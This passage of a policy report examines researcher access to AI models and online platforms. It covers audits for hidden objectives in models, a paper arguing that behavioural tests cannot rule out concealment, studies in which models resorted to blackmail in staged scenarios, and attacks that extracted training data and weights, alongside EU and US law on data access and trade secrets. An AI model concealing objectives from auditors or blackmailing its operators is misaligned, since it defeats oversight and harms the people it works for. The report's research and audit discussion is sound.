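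Reading the training data was more productive. An AI monitor rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each training set for how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was planted, 5 of the 7 with the highest rating were planted. When only one in 32 was planted, 1 of the 3 with the highest rating was. These numbers are very small, and they don't show what share of the planted conversations the monitor caught. Still, a single suspicious conversation could give an auditor the politician's name, which she didn't have when she could only question the model.

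Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box tools on their models, although they think such tools might succeed. Given their result, an access duty that covers a model's weights but not its training data could leave out the more useful evidence.

### Can behavioural tests verify what the law asks?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper by Seth and Sankarapu (2026), looks at the law rather than individual audits. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape human control and can't cause a catastrophe. Developers and evaluators mostly respond with tests of the model's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports.

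Their central argument is that a model that hides an objective throughout testing produces the same record as a model without that objective, so an evaluator can't tell from the record which one she has. They accept that behavioural tests are enough for other purposes, such as measuring bias or showing that a model has a particular ability. They also concede that tools for examining a model's internals aren't mature enough to close the gap alone.

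The argument is valid for a model that conceals its objective in every test an auditor can devise. Many models won't conceal theirs that well, and a failed search is still some evidence that a model has no hidden objective. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden objective, and her method finds such objectives 58% of the time, like the best black-box tool in the AuditBench tests, and never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If her method works only 22% of the time, the average on the models that were hardest to audit, the chance falls to about 8%. These success rates were measured on planted habits, however, and may not carry over to real ones.

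The same reasoning limits white-box audits. A probe that detects nothing may have missed the objective because it was trained on examples that don't resemble it. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Those scenarios came with known answers, which an auditor of a new model doesn't have. Seth and Sankarapu treat this as the strongest objection to their proposal, and reply that an audit using several independent kinds of internal evidence would be harder to fool than an audit using one.

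Their use of the experiment by Marks and colleagues is less convincing. They say that teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team "denied data access", but access to the data may explain the difference just as well as the tools.

The title also exaggerates what the laws require. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and risk assessments, and the EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them and reduce the risks. Neither law requires proof that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may satisfy a statute with its own documents, and say their question is what an outsider could verify. But they had to judge what evidence each of 21 laws and policies "implicitly" assumes, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text.

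As a remedy, they propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The developer would supply a probe that recognises such requests from the model's activations, an experiment showing which components produce the refusal, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat the work in a secure enclave and publish the result even if the replication failed. They admit that the full procedure isn't yet practical for the largest models.

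Seth and Sankarapu also say what would change their minds, including a finding in such pilots that internal evidence is no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling a safe model from one that only appears safe. The AuditBench results point that way, but those models had planted habits and the investigator was a fairly weak AI. The pilots would be a better test, but only a developer can give the access they need.

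### Serious flaws found from outside

Researchers with only a customer's access have made some of the best-known discoveries about AI systems. In 2018, without access to the code, Buolamwini and Gebru used a balanced set of photographs to test three companies' commercial software for guessing a person's gender. The software was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

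In 2023 Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries and got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. OpenAI does not publish that data, and the researchers extracted it through an ordinary account, where an auditor might have expected to need contextual access. They showed that the model leaked text but could not find out everything it had memorised.

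Paying customers have recovered some of a closed model's internals. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes how researchers worked out the width of the internal layers in three older OpenAI models for a dollar or two each, and OpenAI confirmed the widths. Recovering a small part of the weights cost between $4 and $12. OpenAI learned of this serious security flaw from outsiders.

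Behavioural tests have also found that models from different companies will resort to blackmail in some situations. In 2025 Lynch and colleagues, a group that included Anthropic staff, observed this in staged scenarios where the models' goals conflicted with their employer's. The group did not need access to the internals of its competitors' models, but it could not tell from these scenarios how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use.

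### The claims that each level can support

All of these discoveries concern something a system does, and a reproducible example is enough to prove it. A researcher with an ordinary account can also support a claim about frequency, such as that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to poorer patients, if she can send enough queries and the model doesn't change while she is working. For this work, an exemption and a promise not to close her account may be all she needs from the law.

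Testing claims about the limits of a model's ability requires deeper access. A company might say that its model can't help an amateur build a weapon. An evaluator who sees only refusals has tested the safeguards, not the model's knowledge. She needs a version without the safeguards, and preferably permission to fine-tune it in case it is performing below its true ability. Charnock and colleagues would accept black-box access, on the better terms that invited evaluators get, for a minor update or a low-risk model. They suggest grey-box access after a significant jump in ability, and white-box access when a release decision depends on the outside evaluation.

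To explain a fault, a researcher usually needs contextual access as well. The weights may show which components produce a strange answer, but not whether staff knew about the problem before release.

Deeper access gives auditors more ways to look for hidden objectives, and in some experiments it let them find what questioning had missed. But no level of access can yet establish that a model has no hidden objective, so an honest auditor could not sign a certificate saying that, even if a law required one. A law could reasonably require auditors to state what they looked for, what access they had, and how often their methods catch planted faults.

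## How compelled access has worked for online platforms

Social media researchers have spent years asking for access to platform data, so their experience is the best available test of whether an access duty works once it is law. Before there was a duty, they relied on what companies chose to offer. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The European Union has since replaced some of this voluntary access with a legal duty. The United States has considered both a safe harbor and a duty but enacted neither, and the United Kingdom has the power to create access but has barely begun to use it.

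### Two routes to data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Researchers who get data under the article must use it to study systemic risks. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) sorts these into the spread of illegal content and risks to democratic processes, fundamental rights and public health. A company that breaks the act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

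| | Paragraph 12 | Paragraph 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whatever is publicly accessible in the platform's interface | Data the public can't see, such as recommendation histories and internal documents |
| Who decides on applications | The platform | A national regulator |
| Who can apply | Researchers with no commercial interest who can protect the data | The same, but they must also belong to a research organisation |
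| In use since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Under paragraph 12, a researcher applies directly to the platform, which must give her access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. These posts are already public, but a researcher who wants to follow a rumour through a million of them needs a way to collect them automatically.

Access under paragraph 4 takes longer. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would be enough. If not, the researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the act. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base decides, and for most large platforms that is Ireland. If the coordinator approves the researcher, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data.

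The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. Under the text reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, it can do so only if it does not have access to the data, or if supplying the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give access. The coordinator decides whether to accept the change, and the two sides can also try mediation. A platform that thinks the researcher should get nothing may have to use the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law, according to a law firm's guide on Mondaq. Otherwise, under the Law Reform Commission's revised *Broadcasting Act 2009*, it must comply.

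Researchers could not use paragraph 4 until the European Commission set the procedure, which it did in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025). They could apply from October 29, 2025, according to the Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). The regulation also requires platforms to publish an inventory of their data, because researchers can't request data they don't know exists. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) questions whether this will be enough. The regulation doesn't specify which categories of data the platforms must provide, and researchers who have never seen inside a company may still not know how to describe what they need.

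### How X handled applications

X shows how an access duty can fail when the company decides which researchers qualify. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers, in the first decision of its kind under the Digital Services Act. The following month, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a partly redacted copy of the decision as evidence of what they called European censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyzes the parts of the decision that concern research.

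For five months after paragraph 12 took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and did not grant any. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. That figure covers only one month, although people often quote it as X's overall acceptance rate, and most of the other figures are blacked out. X told the Commission that three employees assessed applications, all part-time. The company often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. It repeatedly left applicants without a reply for more than a month but expected them to answer its questions within two weeks.

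X also added conditions that are not in paragraph 12. It turned down researchers outside the EU and steered rejected applicants towards its paid service. The Commission found that researchers need not live in the EU or belong to an institution, and that platforms may not restrict research by charging for access.

X had also insisted that a project be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the Union. Marsh and Seiling imagine an American studying influence campaigns in elections in Europe and elsewhere. X could have objected that she was studying how other people misused X instead of how X itself worked, and that some of her data would concern countries outside the EU. According to netzpolitik.org's *Digital Services Act*, the Commission answered that researchers don't have to prove that the data they request could be used only to study systemic risks in the Union. The Commission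 also said that taking more than two months over an application counts as undue delay.

After the fine, X had 90 working days to propose a remedy, according to the Commission announcement carried by EU Reporter, and the Commission accepted its plan in July 2026. X promised free access, faster screening, and terms of service that don't forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data (collect it directly from the website with software). Under the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has six months to make these changes, followed by an outside audit. A board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit itself, and the Commission clarified several points in response. If X keeps to the timetable, researchers will get this access more than three years after their right to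 it took effect in 2023.

Even that is uncertain, because X has challenged the decision in court. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, suspects that the company made its promises mainly to avoid daily penalties. He cites a tracker of researchers' correspondence with platforms, submitted by the researchers themselves, which showed no case of X granting direct access. Researchers with a grievance may be more likely to submit their letters, but the Commission's own evidence supports the same conclusion.

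### Suing for access in Berlin

Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit that studies elections, got an order against X much faster by going to court itself. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) gives its account.

The organisation lost its first case, over data on German elections, because the court decided it had waited too long to ask for an urgent order. German courts generally expect applicants for such orders to act within a month or two of learning about the problem. For its next project, on online discourse before the Hungarian elections of April 2026, the organisation gave X strict deadlines and sued as soon as X refused.

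The regional court dismissed this case too, for lack of jurisdiction. Claimants must usually sue a company in the country where it is established. For X, that is Ireland, where litigation is expensive and a losing claimant can face a large bill. On appeal, Berlin's higher regional court treated the refusal of access as a tort, a civil wrong for which a claimant can sue a company outside the country where it is established. On February 17, 2026, it ordered X to give the organisation access to its public data, without quotas, until the end of June.

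The court also held that paragraph 12 gives researchers a right of their own (a claim-right, in Hohfeld's terms), which they can enforce without waiting for the Commission. It rejected X's arguments that only individuals could be researchers and that Democracy Reporting International was an activist group with political aims. The second rejection matters well beyond this case, because a company can see almost any critic as an activist.

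Other courts may disagree, because German courts don't have to follow a higher court's ruling in a different case, and Peers notes that EU case law has not settled whether private parties can enforce the act. The strategy also requires having lawyers ready before a platform refuses access, and few university departments have them. But the ruling came in time for the research to be useful, while a Commission fine two years after an election would come too late to help researchers study it.

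### What approved researchers receive

A platform can approve every applicant and still supply poor data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit of Meta's and TikTok's research interfaces, the two most mature. The researchers created automated accounts that posed as ordinary users during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. They recorded every post that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed sent to these accounts, along with the hidden information attached to each post, and then requested the same material through the research interfaces.

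Much of what the accounts had been shown was missing from the platforms' interfaces. Meta's interface leaves out users with too few followers, and this rule alone excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts. Material can take up to four days to enter the interfaces, so Instagram stories, which vanish after 24 hours, never appear in them. Within weeks, between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts had become inaccessible, and the rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. Some of these had already reached millions of views. Platforms often remove posts for breaking their rules, so the missing posts include many that a researcher studying harm would most want to see.

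The posts that remained came with less information. TikTok sends a user's browser 186 parameters about a video but gives researchers only 32 of them. For an Instagram post, the figures are 236 and 100. The platforms mostly removed signs of their own decisions, such as labels showing that they had moderated a post or reduced its reach. This made the platforms' actions harder for researchers to see than those of users. Meta also limited researchers to 1,000 queries a week, and collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts could use them all.

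These figures come from two feeds during two election campaigns, and a different feed might lose more or less. But the researchers could measure the gap only because they had scraped the feeds themselves. Earlier, in 2021, Facebook admitted that data it had given to academics left out about half of its American users, after an Italian researcher noticed that the numbers did not match a report the company had published. Without something to compare the data with, no one outside Facebook would have had much reason to doubt it.

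*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), which reports the audit, explains that platforms still decide which formats, account types and historical records count as public. The act does not define "publicly accessible", and Meta has changed its own definition three times since it launched its interface. X's plan is similarly vague, promising "appropriate volumes" of data without saying what would be appropriate. Bekavac and Palmieri fear that an auditor will check whether X has an application form instead of comparing its data with what users see.

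In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily reached a similar conclusion about Meta and TikTok, finding that neither gave researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Their procedures may have been so burdensome that researchers often ended up with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Thirteen months later the Commission made promises by Meta legally binding. These will make it easier for users to report illegal posts and appeal against moderation decisions, but the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention any measures for researchers.

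### Vetted access in its first year

By May 19, 2026, nearly seven months after the paragraph 4 route opened, national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, the European Commission reported after a meeting with researchers and platforms. Most applicants wanted data from social media companies, on subjects that included illegal content, advertising and AI features. In its Mondaq guide from about the same time, the law firm expected the Irish regulator to send its first reasoned request soon, so no researcher had yet used this route to obtain non-public data from a platform based in Ireland.

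Forty-nine is a small number for a right that covers about 25 services and is open to researchers across Europe. Some researchers may be waiting to see how the first applicants fare. The work is also divided unevenly among regulators. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, warned that many responsibilities would fall to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the largest platforms have their European base in Ireland.

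Almost four years after the act became law in 2022, researchers were still waiting. Any new procedure is slow at first, and a careful regulator should take time over personal data, so it would be unfair to call paragraph 4 a failure on these figures. A legislature that copies this model for AI should expect the vetting body to need staff and written guidance before the duty takes effect.

### Safe harbors and a failed bill in the United States

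American researchers have mostly had to collect data without the platforms' help, and some platforms have punished them for it. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, whose volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, saying that an order from the Federal Trade Commission required it to protect users' privacy. But a commission official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research.

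In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had scraped posts for its reports on hate speech, and claimed the group had cost it tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University had seen this danger early. In 2018 it asked Facebook to change its terms of service so that journalists and researchers could scrape public posts and open temporary test accounts. Facebook did not agree, and in 2022 Abdo and colleagues at the institute proposed a federal law to allow the same on every large platform. It would shield people from lawsuits and prosecution if they collected data to inform the public, took reasonable care of users' privacy and did not overload the service. They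 would not need advance approval, a feature the 2024 proposal for AI testing borrowed.

Under the Knight proposal, researchers could do a lot without a platform's help, because the material is already on their screens. If the law lets them copy it, they can often write the software to do so themselves. But a safe harbor doesn't give them access to posts the platform deleted before they looked, or to the experiments it ran on its users, and the platform may still block their software.

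The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would have combined a safe harbor of this kind with an access duty. Researchers would have sent proposals to the National Science Foundation. Platforms would have had to supply data for the projects it approved, under conditions that protected users' privacy, and the Federal Trade Commission would have enforced this duty. The safe harbor would have protected people who collected public data on their own, whether or not the foundation had approved their project.

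The European audit later showed why the combination was sensible. Researchers who are allowed to scrape a platform can check whether the data it supplies is complete, and those who receive internal data can study things that scraping would not find. Congress enacted neither version, so nobody knows how well the foundation would have chosen projects or how hard the platforms would have resisted.

### The British power

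The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, lets a minister make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Until a minister does so, the act doesn't require any company to supply information. In July 2025 the communications regulator, Ofcom, set out options for researcher access, including clearer guidance on existing law, new duties backed by a regulator, and an independent intermediary to manage access.

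No such regulations appear to have followed by September 2026. That month Boutopoulou, who works for a taskforce on access to platform data, described a growing gap between the demand for independent evidence and researchers' ability to produce it. In her example, Meta had just agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers, and the UK government said it expected similar protections for British users. Outsiders will struggle to find out whether these measures work without the data.

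### What carries over to AI models

Article 40 now applies to one AI product, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls the designation odd and attributes it to ChatGPT's search functions and the act's lack of a category for AI platforms. Paragraph 12 may not give researchers much, because ChatGPT's answers are written for individual users in private conversations and there is no public feed to collect. Paragraph 4 looks more promising, because a vetted researcher could ask for internal documents about how sources are selected for ChatGPT's answers about an election. But both paragraphs concern data, and neither clearly obliges OpenAI to run an experiment on its model for a researcher.

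A law for AI models could avoid some of the trouble that researchers had with X, which judged the applications itself and refused nearly everyone. The European code of practice for AI similarly lets developers choose which evaluators get free access. Paragraph 4 gives the choice to a regulator, and the Berlin ruling suggests that researchers also need a way to enforce their rights themselves. The FRONTIER Act would leave enforcement entirely to government lawyers.

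The act's vague terms let platforms supply less than researchers expected, and a vague duty could let an AI developer do the same. The developer could claim to comply while offering a research interface that runs an older version of its model, omits output probabilities and stops after a few hundred queries. Access levels like those of Charnock and colleagues would make this harder.

The law should also let researchers test the ordinary product without fear of losing their accounts, so that they can compare its answers with those from the research interface. An exemption from liability would then help enforce the access duty, much as scraping did in the audit of Meta and TikTok. Researchers could not check a closed model's activations this way, because no outsider has an independent copy to compare with the ones the developer supplies.

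X told the Commission that confidentiality prevented it from sharing public data with researchers, yet it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. AI developers likewise sell fine-tuning and other advanced functions to business customers. A developer that sells a function to any paying company can't easily argue that the same function is too sensitive for a vetted academic.

Stravato Emes (2026) points out in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* that platform data can show what a system did but not how it affected people. A log may record that a teenager saw a long run of videos about body image, but not how she felt afterwards. Access to a model would leave some of the same questions unanswered, so researchers who want to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier will also have to study the people.

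Other lessons don't transfer to AI models. A platform can send a university a copy of a million posts and have nothing more to do, and even a small random sample may be enough to estimate how common a rumour is. But a random sample of a model's weights is useless because the model works only as a whole, and someone has to run it each time the researcher has a question. An access duty for AI therefore has to settle who pays for the processors and how long the service continues, which Article 40 mostly didn't have to address.

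AI models are in one respect easier to study than social media feeds, because an old version of a model stays the same for as long as the developer keeps it. A feed depends on what millions of people posted that day, so researchers can't recreate the conditions of, for example, last year's election. Stravato Emes notes that findings about a recommender system can go out of date within months, while enforcement takes one to three years.

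The risks also differ. Sharing platform data mainly endangers users' privacy. Leaking a model's weights gives away the product, whereas leaking a million posts doesn't give anyone a working copy of Instagram, because its value lies largely in its users. Article 40's second ground for objection, that access would endanger a platform's security or trade secrets, was meant as an exception, but an AI developer could raise it against almost every request to hold a copy of the weights. Under the same rule, the developer would also have to propose another way to give access. An obvious alternative would be to run the researcher's experiments on its own servers.

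## Trade secrets, constitutional limits and the risk of theft

A developer could ask a court to strike down an access duty. In the United States, it would probably argue that the duty violates the Fifth Amendment by taking its property without compensation, or the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. European courts would consider similar questions about property and the freedom to run a business. A duty that courts upheld could still be unwise if it made the model's weights much easier to steal.

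### When weights are a trade secret

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Under its definition, quoted in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a trade secret must be something that competitors can't readily work out by proper means. The weights of a closed frontier model fit this definition well. They would save a rival the cost of training, and paying customers have recovered only small parts of such weights, all from older models.

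A model's weights stop being a trade secret once they become generally known, even if a thief published them. Showing them to someone in confidence doesn't end their protection. A company can share a secret with thousands of employees and contractors if they all have a duty to keep it, and a researcher could accept the same duty before examining a model's activations. She could still report that the model lies to its users, because that finding wouldn't reveal the weights to a competitor.

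But companies may claim secrecy for much more than their weights. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that nobody can tell whether source code qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, but disclosing it could end the protection. Most companies therefore assert that it qualifies. An access law would need to give someone the authority to check such claims in private.

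### What Monsanto got in return for its data

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case on whether government can force a company to give up a trade secret. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data on their effects on health and the environment. The data had cost Monsanto more than $23.6 million to produce. The company objected that the EPA could disclose the data to the public and use it to assess competitors' applications.

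The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property. To decide whether the government had taken them, the Court used three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. It decided the case on Monsanto's expectations, which depended on when the company had submitted each piece of data.

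Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably have relied on it. From then until September 1978, the law guaranteed protection for data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data later could be a taking. After that, a new law specified what the agency could use and disclose, and Monsanto kept submitting data because it wanted the registrations. The Court found no taking in this last period. In return for their data, the new law also gave companies ten years of exclusive use of data on new active ingredients.

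Even for the middle period, the Court did not stop the agency from disclosing the data. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take property for a public use if it pays, and Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. An AI developer that won a similar case against the federal government might therefore get compensation, which could be very large for a leading model, instead of an order keeping researchers out.

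### Why the cigarette makers won

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health." The companies had spent millions of dollars developing their recipes, and some of their brands were worth billions. They had tried and failed to reverse engineer each other's products, and published lists would have made this much easier.

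In the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), two of three judges found the law unconstitutional. Judge Juan Torruella's lead opinion applied the *Penn Central* test. He found that the companies had at least some reasonable expectation of secrecy and that publication could cost them a great deal. But he relied most on the character of the law, which would have completely destroyed the secrets while requiring the state to show only a possible health benefit.

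Massachusetts replied that companies could avoid the law by not selling tobacco there. Torruella answered that Monsanto had received a registration and a period of exclusive use, while the tobacco companies would get only permission to keep selling a legal product. He did not consider this permission a benefit for which the state could demand their secrets.

The judges disagreed about how far this protection went. According to Holland & Knight (2004), Torruella and the dissenting judge, Kermit Lipez, agreed on the three-part test. Judge Bruce Selya, who cast the second vote against the law, thought disclosing a secret was a taking whenever its owner had reasonably expected to keep it. Torruella warned that this rule would call many existing safety laws into question because it left no room to consider the public interest.

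A more recent Ninth Circuit decision favours the government, and it applies in California, where most of the leading US developers are based. Oregon requires drug companies to explain large price increases and may publish trade secrets from their reports if the public interest requires it. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the court rejected the industry's claim that any such publication would be a taking. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, and the state had never published any of the information they covered. The court was therefore judging the law in general, and a company might do better by challenging the publication of a particular secret.

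The industry group PhRMA (2026) complains in its petition to the Supreme Court that the ruling prevents drug makers from ever bringing a takings claim over their trade secrets. SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* summarises the question as whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have any reasonable expectation of secrecy. The petition was still pending in late June, according to *SCOTUS considers PhRMA challenge to trade secret disclosures* (Serebrov, 2026).

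AI developers could argue that their industry had little regulation when they trained their existing models. A new law would give them notice for future models, but notice may not settle the question. Torruella thought a state could not abolish a property right just by announcing that it no longer respected the right.

### Publication, inspection and deposit

A law that made a developer publish its weights would be the hardest to defend. Publication would end the secret, as it would have in Massachusetts, and the developer would usually get nothing in return. The government could also hardly claim a strong safety interest, since anyone could then remove the model's safeguards. Requiring the developer to publish a small "analog" model instead would reduce the loss, but the developer could still claim compensation for that model's weights and for any secrets they revealed about its larger model.

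Confidential review on the developer's premises is much safer, because the information stays secret and the company can keep selling its model. The tobacco companies that sued Massachusetts had accepted a Texas law requiring similar ingredient lists, which Texas kept confidential when they contained trade secrets. Torruella cited that law as a sign that Massachusetts could have studied the ingredients without publishing them.

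But inspection raises a separate problem. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a California rule requiring farmers to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a taking, even though the access was temporary. The Court added that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally remain lawful, especially as a condition of a permit or licence.

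An official who checks a dangerous model resembles a health inspector, but an academic with a statutory right to enter OpenAI's offices and choose her own questions is closer to a union organiser. A legislature could reduce the constitutional risk by having a regulator appoint her for a defined safety inspection, though this would make her less independent. Letting her work through a remote interface would avoid physical entry, but courts have not settled whether a compelled right to use someone's servers counts as a similar intrusion. The Fourth Amendment may also entitle the company to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before the company faces a penalty for refusing.

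A trade secret survives deposit with a custodian if everyone involved owes a duty of confidence, but the state would still be compelling the developer to hand over a copy of its property. In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington considered a law requiring publishers to give the Library of Congress copies of their books. A small publisher that printed books to order refused and faced fines. The court found a taking because the publisher got nothing in return for the copies. It already had copyright, which now arises automatically.

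The case concerned physical books, and a developer that deposited a file would still have the original. A court might consider that difference important, or it might decide that control over copies is most of what makes weights valuable. The escrow rules would also need to provide for compensation after a leak. Courts don't treat every accidental loss as a taking, so a developer might otherwise have no claim against the government if a custodian's carelessness caused the leak.

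### xAI's challenge to California

The latest test of these arguments concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind generative AI systems available to the public in California. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the summary must cover details such as the datasets' sources and owners, their approximate size, and whether they include personal data or copyrighted material. Developers don't have to disclose weights, architecture or the full contents of a dataset.

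xAI sued just before the law took effect and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company claims that the law breaches the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which made it harder to believe that compliance would be ruinous.

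Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", in a passage quoted by MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but xAI needed to show that it was likely to win. Mondaq points out that the law also covers systems released before the state passed it, when developers had no warning that they would have to publish anything, and this might help xAI later.

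xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. The judges seemed sceptical of its arguments and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, noted.

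The First Amendment protects companies against some laws that make them speak, but how strongly depends on the kind of speech. If a law compels ordinary statements of opinion, courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. They are more lenient about commercial speech, such as facts about a product on sale. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit treated the drug companies' reports as commercial speech and upheld the reporting requirement. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part because he thought making a company explain its pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech.

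California told the appeals court that AB 2013 serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Weld, 2026, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The Knight Institute, a prominent free-speech organisation, supports the law. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

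A developer would have a weaker free speech claim against a duty to let researchers test its model than against a duty to publish its opinion of how dangerous the model is, because allowing tests doesn't require the company to say anything. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court held that requiring law schools to admit military recruiters did not make the schools endorse the recruiters' views. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in AI development, because people use them to communicate ideas to one another, but not the weights, which nobody uses that way.

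### The limits in European law

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret much as American law does, but it allows for access duties. It does not affect EU or national rules that require companies, in the public interest, to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities. It also treats obtaining a secret as lawful when EU or national law requires or allows it. If a statute gave a vetted researcher access to a model, the developer could not use the directive to claim that she had obtained its secrets unlawfully. She could still be liable if she revealed more than the statute allowed.

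The main limits come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 17, the state may deprive owners of property only in the public interest and for fair compensation, though it may regulate how they use it. It is unclear how fully Article 17 covers trade secrets, because the directive creates no exclusive right in them. Any limit on Charter rights must be proportionate, so a legislature that demanded publication would have to explain why confidential review was not enough.

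*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) shows how the EU Court of Justice might balance such interests. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. She wanted an explanation, but the credit company claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court held that this claim did not automatically entitle the company to refuse. The company had to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much the customer could see. An AI law could use the same procedure when a developer claims that a researcher's request would expose a trade secret.

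The AI Act already applies some of these principles. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, much as they must in California. More sensitive material goes to the authorities, and Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, which they must store securely and delete when they no longer need it. These rules suit officials and their appointed experts, but a law that gave independent researchers their own right of access would need to extend the duty of confidence to them without letting developers use it to suppress embarrassing findings.

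### Offering developers a new right

A legislature could avoid much of the constitutional trouble by giving developers something in exchange for access. Patent law, for example, gives a temporary monopoly to inventors who publish their inventions. The state could similarly offer developers a new exclusive right over model weights for a fixed number of years if they gave vetted researchers access or deposited the model with a custodian.

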